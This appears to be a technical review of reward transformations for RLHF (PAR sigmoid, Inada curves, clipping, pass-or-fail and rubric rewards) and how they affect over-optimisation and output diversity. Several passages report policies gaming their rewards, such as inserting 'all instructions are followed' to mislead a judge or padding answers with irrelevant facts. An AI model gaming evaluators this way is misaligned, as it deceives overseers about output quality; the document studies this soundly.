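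When the references' scores are far apart, PAR roughly ranks the response among them, because each term in the average is nearly 1 for a reference that the response outscores and nearly 0 for one that outscores it. PAR caps the reward for outscoring every reference, but it treats all acceptable responses alike only if the references score near the bottom of the acceptable range.

### What the experiments found

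Fu and colleagues tested Gemma2-2B and the larger Llama3-8B, using UltraFeedback and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. The reward models' rankings matched about 70% of the held-out human or AI preferences. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses in both orders.

They compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods. Four change the score before training: taking its log-sigmoid, clipping it to within one standard deviation of a running mean, standardising it by the running mean and standard deviation, and min-max rescaling it by the lowest and highest scores so far. The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality, and a third method penalises large scores while the reward model is learning.

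For Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback, the results after one pass through the data were:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

ODIN and the penalty on large scores also ended at 0.0% on AlpacaEval. In one example, a user asked for salty things to put in oatmeal, and the policy trained on the raw score listed dozens of foods, advised eight hours of sleep and ended by recommending a journey.

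Min-max rescaling is linear at any given moment, yet it came within 4 points of PAR. Much of PAR's advantage over the raw score may therefore come from smaller rewards, which make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues partly tested this by training on the raw score with β = 0.1. That policy reached about the same reward-model score as PAR but had a lower win rate, so a stronger penalty doesn't seem to explain all of the sigmoid's benefit.

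The result for the standardised reward doesn't fit well with the explanation based on the value function. Standardising keeps rewards at a moderate size, but the policy still collapsed. It also preserves the incentive to keep raising the score. Several methods began to over-optimise at a reward-model score of about 6, and neither PAR nor min-max exceeded that score. This suggests that PAR works largely by slowing the policy before it reaches scores where the reward model is unreliable.

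A comparison of the best checkpoints supports that reading. Fu and colleagues reran the benchmarks on the checkpoint from each method that had the highest win rate during training. The raw score now reached 70.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the log-sigmoid 72.2%. They describe peak performance as comparable across the methods and acknowledge that PAR does not improve it. So a developer who evaluates checkpoints with a good independent judge and stops in time could do about as well with the raw score, and PAR mainly protects developers who train for too long.

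PAR's protection against over-optimisation lasted through two passes over the data for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback, while min-max and WARM deteriorated. It was less complete for Llama3-8B on Anthropic's data, where the win rate stayed above 60% between 10,000 and 30,000 steps but PAR showed signs of over-optimisation near the end of a single pass. A sigmoid never becomes completely flat, so a higher score always brings a slightly higher reward.

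Fu and colleagues also tested PAR with GRPO, using groups of five responses. GRPO's normalisation cancels linear transforms, so min-max behaved like the raw score. PAR is nonlinear, so the normalisation doesn't cancel it. PAR was slightly better at the end of training on Gemma2-2B, but the raw score was slightly better on Qwen3-4B. PAR's large gains under PPO therefore didn't carry over to GRPO.

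None of these experiments measured diversity, and the formula for the optimum gives little reason to expect much of it at the KL weight they used, β = 0.005. If π_ref produces two responses equally often, and one scores 2 points above a single reference while the other scores 4 points above it, their PAR rewards are 0.88 and 0.98. At the optimum, the higher-scoring response would be about 600 million times as probable as the other. A ceiling on the reward spreads probability over good responses only if β is large enough compared with the remaining differences in reward.

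### A steeper slope below, a gentler curve above

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also start from the problem that a plain sum of rewards gives equal credit for one more point of harmlessness whether the response is dangerous or already perfectly safe. They use the *Inada conditions*, which economists apply to a person's utility from a good such as bread. More bread always adds utility, but each extra piece adds less than the one before. That gain approaches zero when bread is plentiful and becomes enormous when there is almost none.

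Their *Inada Reward Transformation* approximates this pattern with two pieces that meet at a threshold τ. Let x = r − τ be the distance from the threshold. Then

- u = kx when x is zero or negative;
- u = [(1 + x)^(1−γ) − 1]/(1 − γ) when x is positive.

The number k sets the steepness below the threshold, and γ sets the amount of damping above it. At γ = 0 there is no damping, and the upper piece is x. They chose γ = 1, which makes the upper piece log(1 + x). Its slope is 1 just above the threshold, 0.5 one point above it and 0.2 four points above it. They also chose k = 2, so each point lost below the threshold lowers the reward by twice as much as it would under the raw score.

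This curve has no floor, unlike the sigmoid, and no ceiling, unlike the log-sigmoid. The table shows the effect of these bounds at the optimum. For two responses equally probable under π_ref, it gives the factor by which the better one becomes more probable than the other at β = 0.2. Scores are distances from the reference or threshold.

| Reward | From −4 to −1 | From +1 to +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
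| Two-piece curve (k = 2, γ = 1) | about 10¹³ | 98 |
| Log-sigmoid | about 750,000 | 4.4 |
| Sigmoid | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The sigmoid flattens both sides equally, so it separates a bad response from a very bad one as weakly as it separates two good ones. The log-sigmoid better fits the idea of "good enough" because it flattens only the high side. The two-piece curve also treats the sides differently, but its damping is much weaker.

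Maura-Rivero and colleagues also used the same threshold, τ, for every prompt, which is a problem because each prompt's scores are shifted by an arbitrary amount. They regard a single threshold found by experiment as more principled and scalable than the prompt-specific reference of Wang and colleagues. A single threshold is simpler, but when Wang and colleagues fixed the log-sigmoid's reference at 0, it did worse than no transform.

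### The headline result

For the main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their Gemma policy on the helpfulness data with a KL weight of 0.2. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the raw helpfulness reward, whereas the baseline used the sum of the two raw rewards. They used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to compare the two policies' responses. They chose k = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 from 24 combinations because this setting had the highest average win rate on validation data.

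Excluding ties, the transformed policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the 52% as the share of cases in which it was equal or better, but their own definition leaves out ties. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons and 19% of the helpfulness comparisons. Across all cases, the transformed policy was more harmless about 34% of the time and less harmless about 11% of the time. It was more helpful about 42% of the time and less helpful about 39% of the time.

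The baseline was also weak. Its response to a question about how to check a surge protector contained a request for clarification, a hope that this had helped, and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The same disclaimer appeared in its responses to questions about hot dog toppings and culture. The transformed policy's published answers were more relevant, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not measure diversity across prompts or among several answers to one prompt.

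### Did flattening cost anything?

The ablation compares the chosen curve with two simpler versions, each tested against the same baseline. The preference scores below count a tie as half a win, so 0.50 means no difference from the baseline:

| Curve applied to harmlessness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen curve (k = 2, γ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| No damping above the threshold (k = 2, γ = 0) | 0.57 | 0.59 |
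| No extra steepness below it (k = 1, γ = 1) | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Taken at face value, damping raised harmlessness by 0.04 and lowered helpfulness by 0.07. Which curve is better overall depends on how ties are counted. With ties excluded, the two win rates average 63.5% for the chosen, damped curve and 62.5% for the undamped one. With ties counted as half a win, the undamped curve leads by 58% to 56.5%.

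Here the damped policy was more harmless and less helpful, which is odd. Damping reduces the reward for making an already harmless response even more harmless, so it should leave the policy freer to become helpful.

Variation between training runs could explain this. The reported standard errors, about 0.01, reflect the limited number of test comparisons and don't include that variation. Four harmlessness runs in the full results give a rough idea of its size. They all used k = 1 and γ = 0, which reduces the formula to r − τ, so changing τ only adds a constant to every reward and leaves the optimum unchanged. Their helpfulness scores still ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

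The same check casts doubt on the main result. In one run, Maura-Rivero and colleagues left the harmlessness reward alone and in effect added 3 points to every helpfulness reward. The resulting policy won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, the same as the chosen curve. Adding a constant can still affect training, because the value function has to learn it, so these runs do not measure chance alone. But they show that differences of this size can arise without changing the reward's shape.

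Across settings, 12 pairs of harmlessness runs differ only in the damping. With damping, helpfulness was lower in eight pairs, higher in three and equal in one. It fell by about 0.05 on average, with a standard error of about 0.03, and individual changes ranged from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.14. This weakly suggests that damping reduces helpfulness. The steep lower slope had a larger effect, but not a more consistent one. Removing the steepness cut helpfulness from 0.52 to 0.27 at τ = 0, but raised it from 0.17 to 0.57 at τ = 5.

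A more direct test of lost quality is to flatten the helpfulness reward itself and see whether helpfulness falls. Maura-Rivero and colleagues made nine such comparisons. Helpfulness fell in five and rose in four, with changes from −0.32 to +0.14. These results don't show that flattening reduces quality, but they are too noisy to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

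## Clipping, cut-offs and pass-or-fail rewards

Under a sigmoid, a higher score always earns slightly more reward. With a hard cut-off, two responses beyond it earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either one in training. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends heavily on where it lies and whether it applies to each response or only to an average.

### Five hard transforms

*Clipping* limits a score to a range. A *pass-or-fail reward* keeps only the fact that a response is or isn't acceptable. Developers use five main versions of these:

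- A cap replaces r with min(r, c). It discards every difference above c and keeps every difference below it.
- Clipping both tails uses max(a, min(r, c)), which also raises any score below the floor a to a. It discards differences among very bad responses as well as among very good ones.
- Clipping after normalisation first computes z = (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of recent scores, and then limits z to a range such as −1 to 1. It discards differences among responses that are unusually good or unusually bad for the current policy.
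- A threshold indicator gives 1 if r ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. It discards everything about the score except which side of τ it falls on.
- A yes-or-no verdict comes from a judge, usually another language model, that reads the response and decides whether it is acceptable. There is no score to discard, but also no record of how narrowly the response passed or failed.

The table applies the first four to five responses with scores from −6 to 7.

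| Transform | −6 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 2 | −6 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Clip to between −2 and 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Normalise, then clip to between −1 and 1 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 1 if the score is at least 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The log-sigmoid is a smoothed version of the cap, min(r − r_ref, 0), and never differs from it by more than 0.69. Both reward improvements to poor responses in full, whereas the indicator gives no credit for turning a terrible response into a mediocre one. Viswanathan and colleagues take a middle course by grouping scores into several clusters.

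### Clipping for stability

Clipping entered reinforcement learning as a way to use the same training settings on tasks with different reward scales, not to make agents satisfice. In 2013, DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games with very different point scales, and its researchers replaced each positive reward with 1 and each negative reward with −1. The agents still tried to collect as many rewards as possible, because clipping limited the size of each reward and not the total.

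Developers of RLHF systems have mostly clipped scores to protect training from outliers, though a limit could in principle mark a good-enough level, since a language model usually gets one reward per response. They often set the limits where clipping flattens the reward little or not at all. *POLARIS* (2026), a paper on training small models to write long stories, divides a judge's score by the highest score available and caps the combined reward at 2. The judge's part can never exceed 1, so the cap only has an effect when other parts of the reward push the total above 2.

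In Fu and colleagues' comparison, clipping around a running mean did not prevent collapse. They did not isolate the cause, but one plausible contributor is that the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the highest score that earns extra reward.

### Combining the answers on a checklist

A *rubric* is a checklist of criteria for judging a response. A judge model can answer yes or no on each criterion without the final reward being pass-or-fail, because that depends on how developers combine the answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, with a negative weight for a fault to avoid, and let sᵢ be 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

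u = (sum of wᵢsᵢ) / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to between 0 and 1.

The upper limit never takes effect, because the weighted sum cannot exceed the sum of the positive weights. The lower limit stops penalties from taking the reward below 0, so clipping removes differences only among very bad responses.

Like a plain sum of reward scores, it lets meeting some criteria make up for missing others. Suppose a critical criterion has weight 4 and four minor ones have weight 1 each. A response that meets only the four minor criteria earns 0.5, the same as one that meets only the critical criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as an opportunity for reward hacking.

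An all-or-nothing rule closes that loophole by giving 1 only when a response meets every criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead uses a gate, which gives 0 to any response that fails an essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them, and gives every other response its weighted score. This is nearly the reverse of a satisficing reward, because it distinguishes between responses that pass the gate but not between those that fail it.

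### Four ways to set the threshold

A fixed value of τ is the simplest choice, but it works only if a score means the same thing on every prompt. Bradley-Terry scores don't, because they include an arbitrary shift that can differ between prompts. A judge's verdict avoids this problem if the judge applies the same standard to every prompt.

A reference response sets a separate τ for each prompt, so a better reference makes the task harder. *Writing-RL* (2025) rewarded long pieces of writing by comparing each with a reference text. When the references came from the model itself, the policy soon beat them easily and stopped improving. The best available references made positive rewards rare early on, which destabilised training. *Writing-RL* treats the lack of further improvement with the model's own references as a failure because it aims for ever better writing, but a satisficing reward is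 meant to stop improvement at that point if the references are good enough for users.

A third approach samples responses from the reference policy and sets τ at a chosen percentile of their scores, which fixes the initial pass rate. At the 85th percentile, which Wang and colleagues used for their log-sigmoid, about 15% of the first responses would pass, so training would have some successes to reinforce on every prompt. But because the standard is relative, it fails many good responses on easy prompts and passes the least bad responses on prompts that the model can't handle.

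The last approach takes the percentile from the current batch, meaning the responses that the policy has just produced. At the first training step this gives the same τ as the third approach, apart from sampling error. Later the two diverge. Suppose that scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that their mean is 0 under π_ref, and that training raises the mean to 3:

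| How τ is set | Pass rate at the start | Pass rate after training | Start, with 5 points added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 16% | 98% | almost 100% |
| A reference response that scores 1 | 16% | 98% | 16% |
| 84th percentile of the reference policy | 16% | 98% | 16% |
| 84th percentile of the current batch | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The last column shows why a fixed value is unsafe with shifted scores: nearly every response now passes.

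The batch percentile has a different defect: 84% of responses earn nothing however good the policy becomes, so training keeps shifting probability towards the top 16%. After training, the threshold is about 4, and a response that scores 3.5 fails although it would have passed easily at the start. This isn't satisficing, because a response passes only if it outscores most of the others. Simon's aspiration level could rise too, but his seller could still accept an offer without comparing it with all the others.

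The method for training image generators in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has the same feature. The policy produces two images for a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the winner gets a fixed positive reward while the loser gets a fixed negative one. One image always loses, even when both would satisfy the user, so the reward isn't truly pass-or-fail, although it takes only two values. MARA, a method that GX-Chen and colleagues designed to preserve diversity, also takes its threshold from the current batch.

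### A noisy judge rewards a safety margin

Even with τ in the right place, acceptable responses don't all earn the same average reward if the judge makes random errors. Suppose that a response has true quality q and that, at each reading, the judge perceives q plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The response passes if its perceived quality is at least τ. Its average reward is then its pass rate:

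| True quality relative to τ | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 unit below | 16% |
| At the threshold | 50% |
| 1 unit above | 84% |
| 2 units above | 97.7% |
| 3 units above | 99.9% |

The average pass-or-fail reward from this judge is therefore an S-shaped curve that saturates. The policy can still raise its average reward by replacing barely acceptable responses with ones that pass by a safer margin.

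The size of that effect depends on β. Suppose two responses are equally probable under π_ref, but one is 1 unit above the threshold and the other is 3 units above. With an error-free judge, they would remain equally probable at the optimum. With the noisy judge and β = 0.05, the better response becomes about 23 times as probable as the other. At β = 0.001, even going from 2 to 3 units above the threshold multiplies the odds by about 2 billion.

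This calculation assumes that the judge makes an independent error each time it reads a response. Errors can be independent because some judges sample their verdicts at random. In the rubric-reward formula in *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge model samples "True" or "False" for each criterion, so a response with an 80% chance of "True" earns on average 80% of the reward for that criterion. If the judge averages four independent readings before comparing the result with τ, the standard deviation of the error halves, and a response 1 unit above the threshold passes 97.7% of the time.

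Scoring a response repeatedly doesn't help with errors that recur at every reading. If a reward model always overrates confident prose, a bad but confident response may pass every time, and training will reward the policy for exploiting that error. Once a response passes reliably, improving its true quality further earns no extra reward.

### Thresholds on an average score

A threshold can also act as a constraint on the whole policy instead of a test for each response. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used such constraints in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* to stop rewarding increases in a score once they were no longer useful. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same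 intent, such as asking a question.

They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked an evaluation score built from other measures of text. The evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward level where the decline began the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two proxy points found separately.

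The proxy points then served as thresholds. The two best methods kept the policy as close as possible to π_ref while constraining its average on each reward. One required the average to be at least the threshold, and the other required it to equal the threshold. Both use *Lagrange multipliers*, which are weights on the rewards that training adjusts. A multiplier rises while the average is below the threshold and falls while it is above. In the first method, a multiplier can't fall below zero, so a reward may exceed its proxy point as training raises the other reward. In the second, a multiplier can become negative, which pushes the average back down.

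Both methods beat ordinary PPO on the evaluation score over five runs. The "equal" version scored slightly higher than the other and stayed more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results, so the method depends on finding those points, which requires repeated access to an independent measure of quality.

A constraint on the average does not flatten the reward for individual responses, however. With one reward and a multiplier μ, the problem is to maximise μE[r] − KL(π, π_ref). The solution weights each response by π_ref(y) × exp(μr(y)), which is the ordinary raw-score optimum with β = 1/μ, so the threshold in effect sets the KL weight. Suppose π_ref splits its probability equally between two acceptable responses, which score 1 and 3. If the average has to reach 2.5, the policy must give the higher-scoring response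 a probability of 75%. A pass-or-fail reward with τ = 1 would leave both at 50%. Unlike pass-or-fail rewards, an "at least" constraint on the average also has a stopping rule. If π_ref already meets the required average, the multiplier is zero and the policy doesn't move.

Moskovitz and colleagues averaged measures of lexical diversity and quality into one evaluation score, so a higher score doesn't show that diversity rose. They suggest that constrained training might help prevent collapsed outputs, because constrained problems sometimes require a policy that varies its choices, but they leave the question to future work.

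### Satisficing at inference time

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies a similar constraint while a model generates text. The method, SITAlign, maximises one score, such as helpfulness, subject to minimum levels for others, such as harmlessness. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word), estimates the final scores each would lead to, and reweights the candidates accordingly. Since nothing needs retraining, different users could have different thresholds.

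The case for a threshold on harmlessness rests on a small experiment. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered prompts from a safety dataset, and a reward model gave the answers harmlessness scores between −36 and 0. GPT-4 then judged samples from six equal score ranges. About 90% of responses scoring above −12 were harmless, so the paper concludes that a score above −12 is sufficient.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. About one in ten responses above the line was still harmful, and the share of harmless responses rose with the score. A 90% pass rate may be enough for a quality such as humour but too low for dangerous requests. The constraint also applies to the expected score, not to each response. Equal numbers of responses at −2 and −22 average −12, although half of them are far below the line.

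In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model, and SITAlign had to win or tie at least 50% of the time on harmlessness. It met that condition, and its win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a method that maximises a weighted combination of the scores. In a second test, with a threshold on humour, its advantage in helpfulness was about 10%. But MOD did better on the qualities with thresholds, so part of the difference may reflect a different trade-off. A MOD run with less weight on harmlessness would have been a fairer comparison.

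Varying the threshold gives more useful evidence. As the threshold rose, the win-or-tie rate for harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness declined. This supports the idea that more pressure on a secondary score eventually gains too little to justify the loss on the primary one. It doesn't show an effect on diversity, because the reported results are win-or-tie rates. The primary score also has no upper threshold, so the reward still ranks two equally safe responses by helpfulness.

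### Pass-or-fail rewards in chat

Several groups have trained policies on pass-or-fail judgments of open-ended text and compared the results with those from graded rewards. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on chat instructions with many parts. One example requires a list of five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, with specified formatting for each heading. A fine-tuned judge model checked each criterion, and a response received a reward of 1 only if it met all of them.

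They compared this reward with the fraction of criteria met and with an equal mixture of the two. The scores below are percentages of test responses that met every criterion:

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
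| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 as printed |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but the fractional reward did 8 points better on instructions carried over from earlier turns. On complex single requests, the fractional reward left the model worse than before training. The mixture's three scores average 52.8, not 55.7, which would put it last among the trained models. The benchmark itself uses the all-or-nothing rule, so it favours the all-or-nothing reward.

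He and colleagues suggest that the strict reward pushes the policy towards meeting every criterion. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, about the average in their benchmark, and the judge is right 95% of the time on each, independently. A perfect response then earns the strict reward 66% of the time, and a response that misses one criterion earns it 3.5% of the time. Fixing that one fault raises the average reward by 0.63, compared with 0.11 under the fractional reward. He and colleagues also suggest that fractional rewards may be noisier. The same figures don't clearly support this, because the random error is of similar size under both rewards, relative to these gaps.

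This strictness is a drawback early in training, because a response that goes from meeting three criteria to meeting six still receives almost no reward. Pass-or-fail rewards can also be hacked. In early runs, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. He and colleagues then added one criterion against such statements and another against responses that were cut off. Their benchmarks measure instruction following, not the variety of responses to a prompt.

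Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested a pass-or-fail reward for factual accuracy. Their program retrieved web documents relevant to each prompt, and a judge model scored each response 1 if it found no contradiction with the documents and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, using GRPO. The main graded alternative, VeriScore, rewarded a response according to the share of its factual claims that the documents supported.

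| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Pass-or-fail | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |

The pass-or-fail reward reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore did, with almost none of VeriScore's loss of general quality. Policies trained on VeriScore learned to raise the share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or making safe, general statements.

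The two rewards also used different checking procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making a reward binary. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two variants. Converting VeriScore to pass-or-fail with a threshold of 0.5 still reduced general quality. When the same judge rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a binary verdict, the policy exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles. A binary reward seems to have helped only when combined with a check of the whole response.

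Their reward also covers only one quality, and an empty answer contains no errors. In one of their tests, the policy exploited this at β = 0.001 by giving short, uninformative responses, but at β = 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The KL penalty therefore acted as an unstated second criterion, that responses stay about as useful as before. None of the 14 benchmarks measures the diversity of answers to one prompt.

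### Pass-or-fail rewards in creative writing

Checking whether a piece meets a few constraints is a poor substitute for judging the writing. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on creative tasks with requirements such as word limits and formats. They made their constraint check all-or-nothing because they considered a piece that meets only some of its constraints as useless as one that meets none.

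Training on that verdict alone lowered the model's score on WritingBench, which is marked out of 10, from 6.14 to 5.73. It raised the score on ComplexBench, which tests how well models follow complex instructions, from 74.8% to 83.9%. Training only on a graded reward model for writing raised the WritingBench score to 7.05 according to the results table, although the text gives 6.35, and lowered the ComplexBench score to 68.4%.

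The best results came from combining the two. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of responses and subtracts a penalty from the scores of those that violate a constraint. The penalty is just large enough to put every violator below the group's average. In one example, three responses score a total of 19, and the one that scores 8 breaks a constraint. A penalty of 4 lowers its score to 4 and the group's average to 5, so GRPO makes that response less likely despite its quality. Responses that meet the constraints keep their graded scores. This combination reached 7.93 on WritingBench and 79.0% on ComplexBench.

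Like the gate for rubric rewards, Liao and colleagues' method doesn't treat all acceptable responses as equal. It has one element of satisficing, since it drops a prompt's group of responses from training when all of them score above a high threshold. Liao and colleagues added this filter and two others for unhelpful groups to strengthen the training signal. Together, the three filters raised the WritingBench score from 7.34 to 7.93. The reported benchmarks cover writing quality and instruction following, so they don't measure whether the policy's stories became more alike.

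Pass-or-fail rewards fared better when the verdict covered the whole piece of writing. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. One reward was a judge model's verdict of 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. The other was a graded score from a reward model trained on pairs. Human evaluators then decided what share of the greetings was acceptable:

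| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Pass-or-fail judge, no fine-tuning first | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Pass-or-fail judge, after fine-tuning | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Graded reward model, after fine-tuning | 94.6% | 91.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the pass-or-fail judge is better, but they compare its best result with the graded reward's only result, and those two runs started from different models. When both started from the fine-tuned model, the graded reward led by 1.6 points on common occasions and by 1 point on the others. Without fine-tuning first, training on the graded reward didn't converge. The pass-or-fail reward was therefore easier to train with, but the results were about equally good.

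The judge was also lenient. Its reported accuracy on 1,000 good and 1,000 poor test greetings implies that it passed about 27% of the poor ones. The policy trained on its verdicts still satisfied human evaluators more than 90% of the time, so a fairly inaccurate pass-or-fail signal can be useful.

These results give little information about quality above the acceptable level, because the human evaluation was also pass-or-fail. Evaluators rated each greeting from 1 to 3 on five qualities, and a greeting was acceptable if its weighted average was at least 2. Creativity made up 30% of that average, but evaluators rated each greeting separately, so a policy that sent the same inventive New Year message to everyone could have scored as well as one that wrote a new message each time.

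## The best possible policy under a flattened reward

Most of the experiments on flattened rewards measured quality but not variety. The formula for the optimal policy, π*, still shows how a flattened reward would affect variety if training worked perfectly. π* multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). It may concentrate on a few good responses because their rewards are higher than those of other good responses, or because π_ref already gives them much more probability. Flattening removes or shrinks the differences in reward but does not change π_ref.

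### Five responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only five possible responses, A to E. A score of 2 or more counts as acceptable, so A to D are acceptable and E is not. The table gives the optimal policy at β = 0.1 for four rewards: the raw score, the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid (both with a reference response that scores 2), and a pass-or-fail reward with τ = 2.

| Response | Score | Under π_ref | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Pass-or-fail |
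|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 40% | 0.02% | 5.9% | 18.4% | 53.3% |
| B | 2.5 | 20% | 1.3% | 26.4% | 31.3% | 26.7% |
| C | 3.0 | 10% | 98.6% | 65.8% | 46.4% | 13.3% |
| D | 2.2 | 5% | 0.02% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| E | −1.0 | 25% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Effective number of responses | | 4.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Under the raw score, C's one-point lead over A multiplies the ratio of C's probability to A's by e^10, or about 22,000, raising it from 1/4 to about 5,500. The log-sigmoid cuts the multiplier to about 45, and the pass-or-fail reward cuts it to 1.

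The last row is the exponential of the entropy. It would be 4 if the policy gave only acceptable responses and gave each equally often. (The figure for π_ref is higher only because it includes E.) All three flattened rewards give a much higher figure than the raw score does, but none reaches 4. Under the pass-or-fail reward, A is eight times as probable as D, as it was before training.

Comparing rewards at the same β overstates the benefit of flattening, because a developer who keeps the raw score can also raise β. At β = 0.35, the raw score gives E the same tiny probability as the pass-or-fail reward does at β = 0.1, and the effective number of responses is 2.8, only slightly below the pass-or-fail reward's 3.1. The raw score comes this close because E lies three points below the worst acceptable response, while the acceptable responses lie within one point of each other. If E had scored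 1.9, no value of β would have made it this unlikely under the raw score without also concentrating probability on C.

### Ties keep the odds of the reference policy

When two responses have the same reward, the factor exp((u(y₁) − u(y₂))/β) in the ratio formula becomes exp(0) = 1, which leaves

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂).

β has dropped out. GX-Chen and colleagues draw the consequence that KL-regularised training never raises a rare answer's probability relative to a common one if the two earn equal rewards. In a small simulation, they gave equal rewards to two answers, one of which was 15 times as probable as the other under π_ref, and the ratio was still 15 after training. GX-Chen and colleagues add on their project page that lowering β does not help the rare answer catch up. A developer might expect it to, since a lower β gives the policy more freedom to leave π_ref. But with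 equal rewards the policy has nothing to gain by using that freedom to change the balance.

The same holds for groups of responses. If 80% of the acceptable metaphors for time that π_ref produces involve a river, then 80% of the acceptable metaphors from the optimal policy will too. A pass-or-fail reward can change the overall share of river metaphors only if they pass more or less often than other metaphors.

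When all acceptable responses get the same reward, the optimal policy is exactly as varied among them as π_ref was. GX-Chen and colleagues list equal rewards among the common settings that lead to mode collapse. That fairly describes where the policy ends up when π_ref is very lopsided, but the reward didn't cause the lopsidedness.

### The filtered model as a limit

Under a pass-or-fail reward, every acceptable response gets the same multiplier, e^(1/β), and every other response gets a multiplier of 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of giving an acceptable response by e^(1/β). In the example, those odds rise from 3:1 under π_ref to about 66,000:1. Within the acceptable group, each response has the same share as in the filtered model for any value of β, so β controls only how much probability remains on unacceptable responses.

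As β falls towards zero, that remainder vanishes and the optimum, π*, approaches the filtered model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this convergence for each response's probability and for the total variation distance, which here equals the probability left on unacceptable responses. However, KL(π*, filtered model) is infinite for every β above zero, because π* gives some probability to responses that the filtered model never produces. The filtered model therefore cannot replace π* as the target of ordinary KL-based training, even though the two may be practically identical.

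How small β has to be depends on the prompt. If only one response in a million from π_ref is acceptable, the optimal policy passes about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and working out β from it. To reach 90%, β has to be about 0.23 if π_ref passes 10% of the time and about 0.46 if it passes half the time. If π_ref already passes 90% of the time, no training is needed. Using a single β for all prompts produces very different pass rates, but it doesn't change how likely acceptable responses are relative to each other.

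Many policies produce only acceptable responses, and all of them earn the full reward of 1. The KL penalty selects the filtered model because it is the closest of them to π_ref. For any policy π that never fails,

KL(π, π_ref) = KL(π, filtered model) + log(1/q),

where q is the probability that π_ref gives an acceptable response. The last term is the same for all such policies, and the first is zero only for the filtered model itself.

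In the example, the penalty's preference for the filtered model is clear at β = 0.1 and very faint at β = 0.001:

| Policy | KL divergence from π_ref | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.29 | 0.971 | 0.9997 |
| Always A | 0.92 | 0.908 | 0.9991 |
| Always C | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.9977 |

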